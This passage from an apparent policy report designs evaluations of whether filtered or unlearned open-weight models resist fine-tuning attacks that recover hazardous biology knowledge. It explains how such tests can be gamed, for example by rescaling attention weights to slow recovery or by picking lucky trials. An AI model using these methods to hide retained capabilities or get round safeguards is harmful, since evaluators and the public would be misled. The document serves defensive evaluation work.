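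The limit in step 5 keeps the search from rewarding attacks that merely break the model. Without it, the strongest full fine-tuning attack on one protected model cut its MMLU-Pro score from 40 per cent to zero while its harmfulness score stayed high. But Optuna proposed new settings based only on harmfulness, so it could run trials with settings that step 5 would reject. The limit is also hard to apply with 140 questions. If 10 per cent means a tenth of the original score, a model that starts at 44 per cent may lose 4.4 points, but the standard error of such a score is 4.2 points, so chance could decide whether a trial counts.

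Hossain and colleagues tested whether models refuse to help. They did not test models that lack the knowledge to help, so their figures are not evidence about data filtering. A capability-recovery test could keep their procedure and replace StrongREJECT with a proxy benchmark such as WMDP-Bio, but the best settings would probably differ. Teaching a filtered model virology takes far more training than removing refusals, and a learning rate that is ideal for 64 steps may ruin a model over 10,000.

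### One model, many sets of weights

A search over the usual hyperparameters may still miss the effect of the model's particular weights. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), Rosati, Carbo and colleagues changed how fast the *Deep Ignorance* models learned without changing any answer the models gave before further training. They concluded that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues had credited to filtering was an artefact of those particular weights.

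Their method uses attention, the part of a language model that decides how much each token should draw on the others. The model multiplies a token's activations by one weight matrix to get a "query" q, and another token's activations by a second matrix to get a "key" k. The product of the two sets the strength of the connection. Now multiply all the query weights by a number α and divide all the key weights by α. The product does not change:

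(αq) · (k/α) = q · k

So the model behaves exactly as before, but it trains differently. After the change, each query weight is α times larger, and its gradient (the slope that tells training which way to move it) is α times smaller. A training step therefore moves the query weights by a proportion α² times smaller than before. For the key weights the effect is reversed. With plain gradient descent at learning rate η, the rescaled model learns exactly as the original would if its two sets of weights had different rates:

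query rate = η/α²

key rate = ηα²

With α = 8, the queries learn 64 times more slowly and the keys 64 times faster. With α = 1/24, the queries learn 576 times faster and the keys 576 times more slowly.

Deeb and Roger had defined removal as zero mutual information between the final weights and the fact in question. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues concluded that this definition limits what a developer can guarantee. Rescaling is reversible, so it neither adds nor removes information. A promise that a model with zero information would withstand some number of training steps would therefore have to hold for every rescaled version too. The promised number could not exceed the number of steps that the fastest-learning version could withstand.

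In a simple example, one training step is enough to recover a capability. A model receives X, which is either −1 or 1, and the correct answer is X itself. The model outputs aX, and the developer releases it with a = 0, so its output is always zero and reveals nothing about the answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², whose slope at a = 0 is −1, so one step with a learning rate of 1 takes a to 1, where every answer is correct. The input already contained the answer, so training only had to change a. In a real model, general knowledge of biology could play a part similar to that of the input here.

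### The experiment on *Deep Ignorance*

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues took the unfiltered baseline and the strongly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* and fine-tuned all the weights on WMDP-Bio questions. They held back 100 of the 1,273 questions and made one pass through the rest in batches of four, for 293 updates. They ran each attack three times with the questions in a different order, scored the model every 25 updates, and recorded when it first answered 60 per cent of the training questions correctly. The last two columns give average accuracy in per cent at the end of training.

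| Model | α | Median updates to 60% on training questions | Final, training questions | Final, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| Strong filter | 1 | 150 | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Strong filter | 8 | 125 | 69.3 | 54.0 |

Rescaling the unfiltered model slowed the attack from 125 to 225 updates, more than the 150 needed for the filtered model. Rescaling the filtered model made it match the unfiltered one on the training questions.

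All four rows used plain gradient descent at one learning rate, 0.00025, with no search for any model. Running a separate search for each model would test whether the effect persists.

In one of the paper's experiments, the team froze a small language model and trained only a new layer on top, after multiplying that layer's input by a scale s. At s = 1, the model typically reached the target after one update. At s = 0.02 it took 306 updates, and at s = 0.015 it did not reach the target within 500. Scaling the input this way has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by s², so dividing the rate by s² restores the original run exactly. For s = 0.02, that means raising the rate from 0.1 to 250. A tester who searched only ordinary values would never try that rate, so the slowdown would remain.

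Rescaling queries and keys is harder to undo, because it speeds up one set of weights and slows the other, and no single learning rate corrects both. The evidence comes from an experiment that trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to classify news stories, then used an unlearning method to remove two of the categories. The researchers tried three learning rates for each version of the model, with and without rescaling, and kept the fastest recovery. The unlearned model needed 280 steps to recover, and the same model rescaled with α = 32 needed 25. Both did best at the highest rate tried, 0.003, so the slower version might have caught up at a higher one. The experiment shows that rescaling still affects recovery time after a narrow search, but it did not test a wider one.

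Those figures could reverse a verdict on the unlearned model. A version of BERT-Tiny that had never trained on the news stories took 75 steps on average to learn the two categories. With that version as the reference, the recovery ratio is about 3.7 before rescaling and 0.33 after. Neither ratio is quite fair, because the team did not rescale the reference, which might also have learned faster if they had.

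A tester can handle the problem by searching separate learning rates for the query and key weights, which can reproduce any rescaled run exactly under plain gradient descent. Alternatively, the tester can treat α as another hyperparameter and rescale both the candidate and the reference before each trial, trying a range of values. This is simpler, because rescaling takes a single pass over the weights and needs no extra data. AdamW, the optimizer that Hossain and colleagues used, would reduce the problem but not remove it. It divides each weight's correction by the typical size of its recent corrections, which cancels one of the two factors of α, so α = 8 would change the rates by a factor of about 8 instead of 64.

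### What survives of the case for filtering

The rescaling paper sometimes claims more than its experiment supports. Its discussion rightly says that the results limit what information removal can guarantee. But its introduction suggests that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance once a tester allows for rescaling, and this stronger claim has several problems.

By the team's own argument, a fair comparison uses the fastest version of each model. But they compared the filtered model at α = 8 with the unfiltered model at α = 1, and did not try to speed up the unfiltered model, which might have made it the faster one again.

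Slowing the unfiltered model also protected nothing, because rescaling leaves its answers unchanged and it could already answer the biology questions before the attack. O'Brien and colleagues had measured its accuracy on the full WMDP-Bio set at 52.8 per cent, and the slowed attack ended at 42.7 per cent on the held-back questions. If those figures are comparable, the attack made the model worse, and an attacker would keep the original copy. A query rate 576 times higher than intended could easily cause such a drop.

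The measurements are also coarse, since the original gap between 125 and 150 updates is a single 25-update interval. The 60 per cent threshold applies to questions whose answers the attack was teaching, so it partly measures memorisation. The rescaled filtered model still finished 6 points behind the unfiltered one on the held-back questions, but with only 100 questions that gap could be due to chance. Some of the filtered model's gain may also come from WMDP's near-duplicate questions, which Deeb and Roger had to remove from their own experiment.

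The new experiment does not challenge the central comparison in *Deep Ignorance*, between filtered models and models with safeguards added after training. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues tested none of those safeguards, and their attack used about 1,200 questions instead of 305 million tokens of scientific papers. The case that filtering works better than those safeguards therefore stands. But it no longer looks safe to treat the number of tokens a filtered model withstood as a fixed property of filtering, since a better-prepared attack might need fewer.

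### The search space

A rule must first specify the range of settings the tester may try. Published attacks offer a starting point. The learning rates in *TamperBench* range from 0.000001 to 0.001, which covers every rate in the table for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the fastest rates that Rathi and Radford found for their own models.

The tester should draw learning rates evenly on a logarithmic scale. On a linear scale, about 90 per cent of the trials would use rates above 0.0001, the rate at which the locked model diverged. A rule should also require the tester to widen the range and search again whenever the best setting falls at the edge of the range. This rule would have caught the problem in the BERT-Tiny experiment.

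Searching over more settings does not always find a stronger attack. Hossain and colleagues ran 70 trials of a LoRA attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then another 70 in which the search could also try two more optimizers, and the larger search found nothing stronger. Using 3,000 harmful examples instead of 64 did raise the best harmfulness score, from about 0.63 to about 0.7. A regulator might therefore fix the optimizer and use the trials to search over the learning rate and the rescaling factor. The tester can also leave run length out of the search if the learning-rate schedule is constant, because one long run gives the whole recovery curve.

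### How many trials

Suppose that a share q of the settings in the search space gives an attack close to the strongest available. If the tester draws n settings independently at random, the chance that at least one of them falls in that share is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Forty random trials have about an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) of including at least one of the best 5 per cent of settings (q = 0.05), so about one search in eight would miss them all. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes 59 trials. If only 1 per cent of settings work well, 40 trials find one about a third of the time, and a 95 per cent chance takes 299 trials.

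If the learning rate were the only setting that mattered, 5 per cent of *TamperBench*'s search range would be a band whose highest value is only 1.4 times its lowest. The formula also covers only the space the tester chose, so if no setting in that space works on a locked model, more trials will not help.

A recovery ratio depends on two searches, one on the candidate and one on the reference, and a miss in either distorts it. With 40 trials each, the chance that both find a configuration in the best 5 per cent is 0.87 squared, or about 76 per cent. With 59 each it is about 91 per cent, and reaching 95 per cent takes 72 each, or 144 attacks in all. If each attack cost as much as the longest one in *Deep Ignorance*, computation would cost between about $3,700 and $14,700 in total at the rental price assumed earlier.

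The formula holds only for independent random draws, so it does not describe the 40 Optuna trials in *TamperBench*. Optuna's proposals depend on earlier results, which usually lets it find strong settings sooner, but it can also get stuck in a mediocre region. Two laboratories could also end up running different searches, because a small difference in one early score, caused only by different chips, can change every later proposal. Random draws waste more trials, but they seem the better choice for an official test because the regulator can publish the complete list of settings in advance. A developer or institute that wants a stronger attack can run an adaptive search afterwards.

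### Stopping, seeds and equal effort

The rules should specify when each run ends and when the whole search ends. A run should continue to the token budget unless the loss diverges, because a model that improves little at first may recover later. The search should end after a fixed number of trials so that every model gets the same effort. Stopping after, for example, ten trials without improvement might save compute, but it would give the least effort to models that respond poorly to the first few settings.

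Results also vary by chance with the random seed, which determines the order of the training examples. In the experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an attack on a model treated with gradient difference took 223 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 248. Those figures are consistent with two runs that recovered the knowledge in about 80 steps and one that failed to recover it in 510. If a tester had done only the third run, the safeguard would have looked strong. The rule should therefore require testers to rerun the best few settings several times with new seeds and publish every result. The three repeats that Rosati, Carbo and colleagues used are a reasonable minimum.

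Equal search means that the candidate and the reference get the same search space, number of trials and seeds. Each model keeps its own best setting, even if the two differ, because the purpose is to compare how fast each can learn under the attack that suits it. The simplest way to do this is to run the full published list of settings on both models. If the tester widens the range for one model, they should widen it for the other.

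One objection is that equal effort favours a developer whose model is unusual. A locked candidate may need a strange combination of settings, while an ordinary reference learns well under almost any. The same 72 trials could then find the best attack on the reference but miss the best attack on the candidate, which would raise the recovery ratio and make the candidate look more resistant than it is. The regulator can reduce this risk by requiring the developer to disclose any treatment that affects training, and by giving the tester extra trials on both models when they respond very differently to the same settings.

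### Choosing the best trial without inflating its score

The search picks the trial with the highest score, and some of that score is luck. Suppose a tester runs 40 trials that all produce models with a true accuracy of 50 per cent, and scores each model on a 100-question test. Each score has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest score will on average be about 2.2 standard errors above the true accuracy, so the tester will report about 61 per cent. With all 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions, the standard error falls to 1.4 points and the inflation to about 3 points. In practice the models answer the same questions and make similar mistakes, so the inflation will usually be smaller, though not zero.

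This matters especially for parity because the tester scores the unfiltered baseline once to fix the parity level, then compares it with the best of many attacked copies. A candidate whose true score is 5 points below the baseline could reach parity by luck, which would make its tokens to parity too low. Luck could also lower the reference's tokens to parity, but not necessarily by the same amount, since the reference may approach parity more slowly and spend longer close enough to reach it by luck.

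Hossain and colleagues do not describe using a separate set of questions to choose the best trial, or repeating runs with different seeds. Their main conclusion still holds, because the attacks raised harmfulness by far more than chance could explain. But the 0.01 difference between the worst cases for Triplet and the unprotected model is too small to be meaningful.

The remedy is to split the questions before the search begins, using a selection set to choose the best setting and a separate test set to produce the reported score. With WMDP-Bio, 400 questions could go to selection and 873 to the test, which would give the final score a standard error of about 1.7 points. Near-duplicate questions must go in the same set, or the test set will repeat part of the selection set. The questions that measure general ability also need to be split, because a trial can pass the utility constraint by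 luck.

For each token count on a recovery curve, the tester picks the setting with the highest accuracy on the selection set and plots that setting's accuracy on the test set. This can slightly understate the strongest attack, because the setting that scores best on the selection set is sometimes not the strongest one. A larger selection set reduces that error but leaves a smaller test set, which makes the final score noisier.

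The split removes luck in the questions but not luck in training, and the tester should treat the two differently. Easy questions raise a model's score without making it more capable, whereas a lucky training run produces better weights, which an attacker who ran the same 72 trials could keep and use. The strongest copy's score on the test set is therefore a fair estimate of what one attacker achieved, and the runs with new seeds show how often another attacker would do as well.

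## Scoring the result and setting the pass criterion

A score of 46 per cent on WMDP-Bio after a fine-tuning attack does not by itself show that a candidate has recovered knowledge of biology. Guessing gives 25 per cent, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer also gives 46 per cent. The attack may have restored knowledge of viruses, or it may have taught the model how the question writers tended to phrase correct answers.

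### Questions that give away their answers

To measure the problem, O'Brien and colleagues showed three other language models the four answer options without the question. The models scored 54.7, 51.4 and 50.1 per cent, and all three chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions. Had their successes been independent, this would have happened on only about 180 questions, so the models were probably using the same cues. The team removed these 405 shortcut questions and kept the other 868 as a "robust" set. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

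| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

The filtered models scored about twice the score expected from guessing on the shortcut questions, so those questions do contain usable cues. But the baseline led the strongly filtered model by 24 points on those questions and by less than 9 on the others. If spotting the cues took no biology, its lead should have been smaller on the shortcut questions. A model with knowledge of biology can probably recognise a true statement without seeing the question. The robust set is therefore cleaner, but it also leaves out some questions that measured real knowledge.

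The team's other remedy was cloze scoring, which hides the options. For each question, the tester runs the model four times, once with each possible answer, and calculates the probability the model assigns to that answer, averaged over its tokens so that short answers have no advantage. The most probable answer counts as the model's choice. Cloze scoring cannot work for questions with options such as "all of the above". The team used OpenAI's o3 model to find and drop 197 such questions, which left 1,076.

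Cloze scoring separated the models better. The baseline led the strong filter by about six standard errors, compared with fewer than four on the robust set. But the baseline scored only 11 points above chance, so parity with it is close to guessing, and a candidate could reach it with a few lucky answers. A stronger baseline would help more than a more sophisticated scoring method.

Practice with the multiple-choice format can also raise a score. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their baseline and their weakly filtered model on about 99,000 general multiple-choice questions, after removing any that matched their blocklist of suspect terms. Both models gained about 2 points on the robust set. A regulator should expect a rise of that size from any attack that uses question-and-answer data, and should not treat it as recovered knowledge.

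### What counts as an answer

Some unlearned models do not answer in the required form. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested Zephyr-7B after treatment with RMU and found that only 40 per cent of its responses were a single letter from A to D. About 40 per cent of those were correct. The team gave every other response 25 per cent credit, as if the model had guessed, which makes the overall score about 31 per cent. The score would be 16 per cent if the tester counted those other responses as wrong, and 40 per cent if the tester left them out. If a model must score below 35 per cent to pass, this one passes under the first two conventions and fails under the third.

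The simplest fix is to ignore what the model writes and compare the probabilities it gives to the four answer letters, so that every question gets an answer. Jang and colleagues found that this method agreed closely with scoring written answers for most unlearned models, though RMU was an exception. A rule should require the probability method for every model in the test, because the attack may restore a model's ability to answer in the right format, which could be mistaken for recovered knowledge.

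The tester also has to choose whether to report the score after the attack or the gain over the score before it. If one candidate rises from 26 to 50 per cent and another from 45 to 52, the first gains far more but the second ends up more capable. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports both figures and measures recovered knowledge by accuracy after the attack, on questions that the attack did not use, because gains are hard to compare when models start from different scores. The score after the attack is the better choice for a pass rule.

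### Text loss, written answers and refusals

Guessing on four-option multiple-choice questions gives a score of about 25 per cent, so these tests cannot rank models that are all near that floor. In Rathi and Radford's study, filtering left the largest models around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but written answers showed a difference. The models answered common health questions from web searches, and Claude Sonnet 4 graded the replies. Models trained with token filtering scored about ten times lower than the baseline for correctness and four times lower for relevance and coherence. Document filtering had a milder effect.

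Text loss also avoids the floor. Every token of a test document contributes to it, so it changes smoothly during an attack and gives a detailed recovery curve even for small models. But Rathi and Radford point out that loss on medical text favours their own method, because it measures how well a model predicts medical words, which their method stops the model from learning to do. An attack could also lower the loss by teaching a model the style and vocabulary of medical papers without many of the facts. Loss is therefore useful for choosing which parts of the curve to examine closely, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a model passes.

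Refusal measures do not directly measure capability. StrongREJECT, which Hossain and colleagues used, rates how far a reply complies with a harmful request and how specific and convincing it is. A filtered model that confidently invents a procedure could score high although it lacks the relevant knowledge. A model can also score low without refusing. Before any attack, the version of Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions scored 0.64 and the version without that training scored 0.31, a difference that Hossain and colleagues attribute mostly to the second model's difficulty in following instructions. A regulator testing whether a capability is absent should use refusal scores only as background.

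The verdict could then depend mainly on cloze accuracy, with accuracy on the robust set as a check. Written answers are expensive to grade and their scores depend on the grader, but they are closest to what a user would receive. They are therefore worth adding for the final attacked copy of a model whose weights the developer wants to publish.

### Models too damaged to score

The utility constraint limits how much general ability an attacked model may lose, which keeps the search from choosing attacks that merely break the model. In the extended version of their paper, Hossain and colleagues measure general ability on 560 questions instead of 140. This halves the standard error to about 2 points, so whether a trial counts depends less on chance.

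The constraint matters less when the tester measures knowledge. A badly damaged model may comply with every harmful request, but it cannot answer biology questions correctly except by chance. A tight limit could even produce a false pass by excluding an attack that restored the model's knowledge of virology but damaged its knowledge of history, a loss an attacker would gladly accept. The tester should therefore report the best scores with and without the constraint, and look at written answers if the two differ widely.

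Damage to the candidate before the attack is a more serious problem. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a relearning attack on 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The version treated with RMU regained 27 points on the biology and cybersecurity questions, and one treated with a variant of RMU regained 30. Versions whose general behaviour had collapsed during unlearning regained little, so a tester who looked only at recovery would have rated them the most secure.

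A limit based on the candidate's own starting score does not catch damage done before the attack. Tamper attack resistance had already lowered its model's MMLU-Pro score by more than half, partly because the model often stopped using the requested answer format, and the limit covers only further losses caused by the attack. The tester should compare the candidate's general ability with the reference model's before the attack, and decline to issue a verdict if the candidate is far behind.

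### When the answer is in the prompt

All these scores measure what a model can answer from its weights. O'Brien and colleagues also tested how well their models could use a document they were given. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question from each of 1,000 abstracts in the WMDP-Bio forget set. Each question was meant to be answerable by an expert unaided, and to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. Each model took the test "closed-book", with the question alone, and "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt.

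Both the baseline and the filtered models did well on the open-book test. Filtering had removed facts from the weights but not the ability to read a passage about viruses. Models that combined filtering with circuit breaking mostly failed to answer even when given the abstract, because circuit breaking disrupts the processing of such text. But after a fine-tuning attack, every model could use the abstracts.

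The open-book score does not measure hidden knowledge, since a reference model that never saw the hazardous data would also do well. But it limits what a pass means, because a closed-book score understates what a model can do for a user who has the right papers. O'Brien and colleagues reply that such a user could read the papers, so the model would add little. That is convincing for questions that are trivial to answer with one abstract, but less so for work that draws on dozens of papers, which their test did not cover.

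O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer that keeps its weights private could train a filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive papers only for users it trusts. The tester would then need to run the open-book test on the whole product, because the model alone would pass whether or not the product connects it to the database.

### Three pass rules

Regulators could turn the scores into a verdict in at least three ways. Under a ceiling rule, the candidate passes if its best score within the fine-tuning budget stays below a fixed level. Under a token rule, it passes if it needs at least a certain number of tokens to reach parity. Under a difference rule, it passes if its score after the same attack is not meaningfully higher than the reference model's.

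The table applies the rules to four invented candidates. The unfiltered baseline scores 65 per cent and the budget is 300 million tokens. The ceiling is 50 per cent, the minimum is 100 million tokens and the largest acceptable difference is 5 points. Each middle column gives the score at the end of the attack and the tokens to parity. For now, the scores have no sampling error.

| Candidate | Candidate's result | Reference's result | Ceiling rule | Token rule | Difference rule |
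|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability absent | 40%, not reached | 39%, not reached | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Quick learner | 66%, 20 million | 65%, 22 million | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Weak hidden knowledge | 48%, not reached | 36%, not reached | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Strong hidden knowledge | 66%, 2 million | 65%, 200 million | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The main objection to using the difference rule alone is that it passes the quick learner. The developer may have filtered the data perfectly, but the model is so capable in general that it learns the subject within the budget, as does its reference. It passes because it has no hidden knowledge of the subject. Anyone who downloads it can still make it as capable as the unfiltered baseline with 20 million tokens of training, which would take a small team a few hours at most.

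A ceiling alone has the opposite weakness. The third candidate gained from the attack in a way its reference did not, so it almost certainly held some of the knowledge beforehand. It passes because that knowledge was too patchy to raise its score above 50 per cent. A better attack might later recover more, and the developer's claim that the model lacks the capability was already false.

The token rule and the ceiling rule always agree in this table, which is no accident. Let S(n) be the best score the attack has reached after n tokens. S never falls, so the candidate needs more than N tokens to reach the parity level s\* exactly when:

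S(N) < s\*

A token rule is therefore a ceiling set at the baseline's score and checked after N tokens. It can still give a different result from a ceiling that the regulator sets below the baseline's score or checks at a different point. If the baseline scores above 60 per cent, a candidate that jumps to 60 per cent within 100,000 tokens and stays there would pass the token rule but fail a 50 per cent ceiling. A ceiling that the regulator chooses in advance is harder to manipulate, because the baseline's score depends on which model the developer happened to train.

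The last candidate shows a flaw in the simple form of the difference rule. It regained the capability a hundred times faster than its reference (a recovery ratio of 0.01), but the reference caught up by the end of the budget, leaving no difference between them. The tester should compare the two models at several points, for example after every doubling of the number of tokens, and require the candidate to pass at each one.

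Testing at several checkpoints would normally call for a statistical correction. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies such corrections because a researcher who makes many comparisons will find some differences by chance. The correction is unnecessary here because a model must pass at every checkpoint, so one lucky result is not enough. This requirement produces more false failures, which the regulator can limit by setting only a handful of checkpoints.

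### Differences that the test cannot see

The difference rule also depends on an attack strong enough to recover something. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the same relearning attack on several unlearned models and on a reference trained without the removed text. With stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training method, no model recovered anything at the learning rate the researchers used. With another optimizer, Adafactor, every model lost its general ability. A tester using either one would have found no meaningful difference between any candidate and the reference, and would have passed every candidate. With AdamW, the differences were clear, and one unlearned model recovered almost everything after ten passes through the attack data.

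An insensitive score has the same effect. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, removed single categories from image classifiers, then used five example pictures to try to recover them from the networks' internal activations. With ten broad categories, the attack recovered about 93 per cent after unlearning and 41.5 per cent from a model retrained without the category. With a hundred finer categories, it recovered 25 to 27 per cent after unlearning and 25.5 per cent from the retrained model. The similar scores in the second experiment are weak evidence that unlearning worked as well as retraining, because even an untrained network reached 22.4 per cent, which left almost no room for a difference to appear.

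Both cases need a positive control, meaning a model known to hide the capability. If the attack and scoring method cannot distinguish this model from the reference, no model may pass under the difference rule.

### Why require both a ceiling and a difference test

The ceiling limits how capable the model becomes in an attacker's hands, and the difference test checks whether the developer's claim is true. A regulator who requires both would pass only the first candidate in the table.

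The quick learner should fail even if its developer removed the data and removing more would not help, because a rule about releasing weights exists to limit what happens after release, whether or not anyone is at fault. The consequences for the two developers should differ, though. The developer of the quick learner could keep the weights private and describe its filtering truthfully, while the developer of the model with weak hidden knowledge would have to withdraw its claim even if the regulator allowed the release.

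The ceiling is harder to defend because nobody has shown which WMDP-Bio score corresponds to a real increase in danger. Any number is therefore partly arbitrary, and more models will exceed it each year as models generally improve. The difference rule avoids this problem by comparing the candidate with a reference model. But without a ceiling, a model would pass however dangerous it became, as long as its reference became equally dangerous. An arbitrary ceiling that the regulator reviews regularly seems better than none. A defensible starting point is the score that models already available for download reach under the same attack, since a candidate below that score adds little to what an attacker already has.

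### A worked non-inferiority test

Scores contain sampling error, so the difference rule needs to be a statistical test. Medical researchers use non-inferiority tests to check that a new drug is not much worse than an established one. A similar test here checks that the candidate is not much more capable than the reference.

Suppose that after the attack the candidate scores 41 per cent and the reference 38, and the regulator's margin is 5 points. The observed difference is 3 points, but the true difference could be larger. The tester calculates a one-sided 95 per cent upper bound, where p is each model's score as a fraction and n the number of questions:

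upper bound = 0.41 − 0.38 + 1.645 × √[0.41 × 0.59 / n + 0.38 × 0.62 / n]

The candidate passes only if the bound is below 0.05, or 5 points. With 1,000 questions, the square root is about 0.022, the bound is 6.6 points and the candidate fails. With 4,000 questions, the square root is half as large, the bound is 4.8 points and the candidate passes. The scores are the same in both cases, but only the larger test can rule out a difference of 5 points. If the true difference were 5 points, the candidate would pass about one time in 20.

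An ordinary significance test would have given the opposite verdict at 1,000 questions. The 3-point difference is only 1.4 standard errors, so a tester would report no significant difference and might pass the model. Habbati and colleagues warn against this reading because a test that is too small can miss a difference. They used a formal equivalence test instead, which checks for differences in both directions, but a regulator has no reason to fail a candidate for scoring below its reference.

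The calculation assumes that the two scores are independent samples, as if each model answered its own randomly drawn questions. In practice, both models answer the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that this usually makes the estimated difference more precise, because the models tend to do well on the same questions, so the luck of which questions were drawn partly cancels out. Other departures from the assumption loosen the bound. The table gives the upper bound, in points, for the same pair of scores.

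| Assumption | 1,000 questions | 4,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Same questions, correlation of 0.5 between the models' answers | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Independent samples, related questions that raise the standard error 1.88 times | 9.8 | 6.4 |
| Independent samples, training runs that vary by 2 points | 8.9 | 8.0 |

The factor in the third row comes from Miller's measurement on a mathematics test that repeats each problem in several languages. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, related questions tripled the error. WMDP-Bio contains near-duplicates, so its 1,273 questions carry less information than 1,273 unrelated ones would. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula that corrects for groups of related questions. It also recommends a check when some groups are much more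 repetitive than others, as is probably true of WMDP-Bio.

Variation between training runs is the most expensive problem to address. If each model's score has a standard deviation of s between fine-tuning runs, and the tester averages r runs per model, the quantity under the square root grows by 2s²/r. If s is 2 points and each model gets one run, the bound stays at about 7.7 even with unlimited questions. Bringing it under 5 with 4,000 questions takes about 29 runs per model, or eight if s is 1 point. Habbati and colleagues found variation of 3 to 4 points between runs of their classifiers, though language models may differ. The tester should measure s before deciding how many runs to do.

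These repeats measure only the variation from the fine-tuning attack. The candidate and the reference each come from a single pretraining run, and adding more fine-tuning runs cannot measure how different either model would have been if the developer had pretrained it again.

### Choosing the margin

Habbati and colleagues set their margin at 5 points before the experiment, slightly above the variation between runs, so that a difference within it would be indistinguishable from noise. Setting the margin in advance is right, but a regulator should not base it on variation between runs, because a noisier laboratory would then get a more lenient margin.

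The pass margin should be a share of the gap between the unfiltered baseline and the reference, because that gap is the capability at stake. On the robust set, the baseline in *Deep Ignorance* scored only about 8 points higher than the strongly filtered model. With a 5-point margin, a candidate could keep more than half of that lead and still pass. If the baseline scored 63 per cent and the reference 38, the same margin would be a fifth of the gap, which is easier to defend. A regulator could limit the margin to a fifth of the gap and reject any proxy benchmark on which the gap is too small to test.

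A tight margin requires many questions. If the candidate is identical to the reference and both score 38 per cent, then with a 5-point margin and independent samples, the candidate has an 80 per cent chance of passing with about 1,170 questions and a 95 per cent chance with about 2,040. If the candidate is truly 3 points better, an 80 per cent chance requires about 7,400 questions. Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for new tests, but his worked example assumes that the models answer the same questions and receive partial credit according to the probability they give to the right answer.

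That kind of credit could save money here too. In one of Miller's examples, it has a third of the variance of right-or-wrong marking. But a model that slightly prefers the right answer would then score only slightly above chance, so the scores of weak models would bunch together and the gap would shrink along with the noise. The regulator would have to set a new margin for such scores.

### Who should bear the cost of error

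Every pass rule produces two kinds of error. A false pass lets through a model with the capability hidden in it, which harms the public. A false failure stops or delays an honest developer, which harms the developer and everyone who would have used the model.

Suppose 80 of 100 candidates are identical to their references and the other 20 have a true difference of exactly 5 points. Under the test above with 1,000 questions, about 60 of the identical models pass and 20 fail, while one of the other 20 passes. About half of the 39 failures are therefore identical models. With 4,000 questions, nearly all the identical models pass, and still only one of the other 20 does.

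The main reason to put the burden of proof on the developer is that a small, noisy test would favour the developer if the regulator had to prove a difference. With 100 questions, even a 10-point gap would usually not be statistically significant. Under a non-inferiority test, a small test makes it harder for the developer to pass, which gives the developer a reason to pay for a better one. Another reason is that the developer knows most about how it trained the model.

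The burden would be heavier for a university or a small company than for a large laboratory. Running the attack is a minor part of it. At the rental price assumed earlier, 29 runs on each of two models the size of those in *Deep Ignorance* would cost between about $1,500 and $6,000, much less than pretraining a reference model. Writing good questions costs more than the runs, but the same set can be used for every candidate, so a public body could commission the questions and developers could do the runs.

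The test should be stricter when a mistake can't be undone. A regulator can order a company to withdraw a model it runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall published weights. The regulator might therefore accept a 20 per cent chance of a false pass for a private model and 5 per cent for an open one. The worked example would then pass as a private model even with 1,000 questions, because its one-sided 80 per cent bound is about 4.8 points.

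### What an inconclusive result should mean

A non-inferiority test can be inconclusive. In the worked example with 1,000 questions, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.6 to 6.6 points. Because that range includes the 5-point margin, the result shows neither that the candidate hides a capability nor that it lacks one. With 4,000 questions, the range is 1.2 to 4.8 points. The candidate is measurably better than its reference, but by less than the margin, so it passes. It would clearly fail only if the whole range were above 5 points.

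A rule with only two verdicts must assign one of them to uncertain results, which researchers can then easily misread. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), which designs an evaluation for copyright disputes under EU law, tests whether unlearned models still match the originals to within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. On many measures it could not establish a match, and it describes equivalence as rejected, even though the scores in one of those cases were 1.0 and 0.979. The samples were probably too small to show a match, which is different from showing a mismatch, and that difference could decide a court case.

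The effect of an inconclusive result could depend on the legal decision at stake. If a developer needs permission to publish weights, it has not met its burden of proof, and permission should wait. If the regulator wants to fine the developer for a false claim, the regulator bears the burden, and an inconclusive result should never be enough. A developer whose result is inconclusive could still offer the model through its own interface, if it describes the capability as suppressed and does not claim to have removed it.

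The developer should also be allowed to retest after an inconclusive result, but not to keep trying until it passes by luck. If each retest started afresh, a model exactly at the margin would have a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts. A retest should therefore add new questions and runs to the existing results, up to a maximum size that the regulator sets before the first test, and use a stricter bound to allow for the extra look at the data. If the result is still inconclusive at that size, the developer has failed to show that the capability is absent.

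## Making results repeatable between laboratories

Two laboratories that test the same model under the same rules should reach the same verdict, but research on defences against fine-tuning suggests that they often would not. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams testing their own defences often claim that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. The best result that Casper and colleagues know of from an outside test is several hundred training steps.

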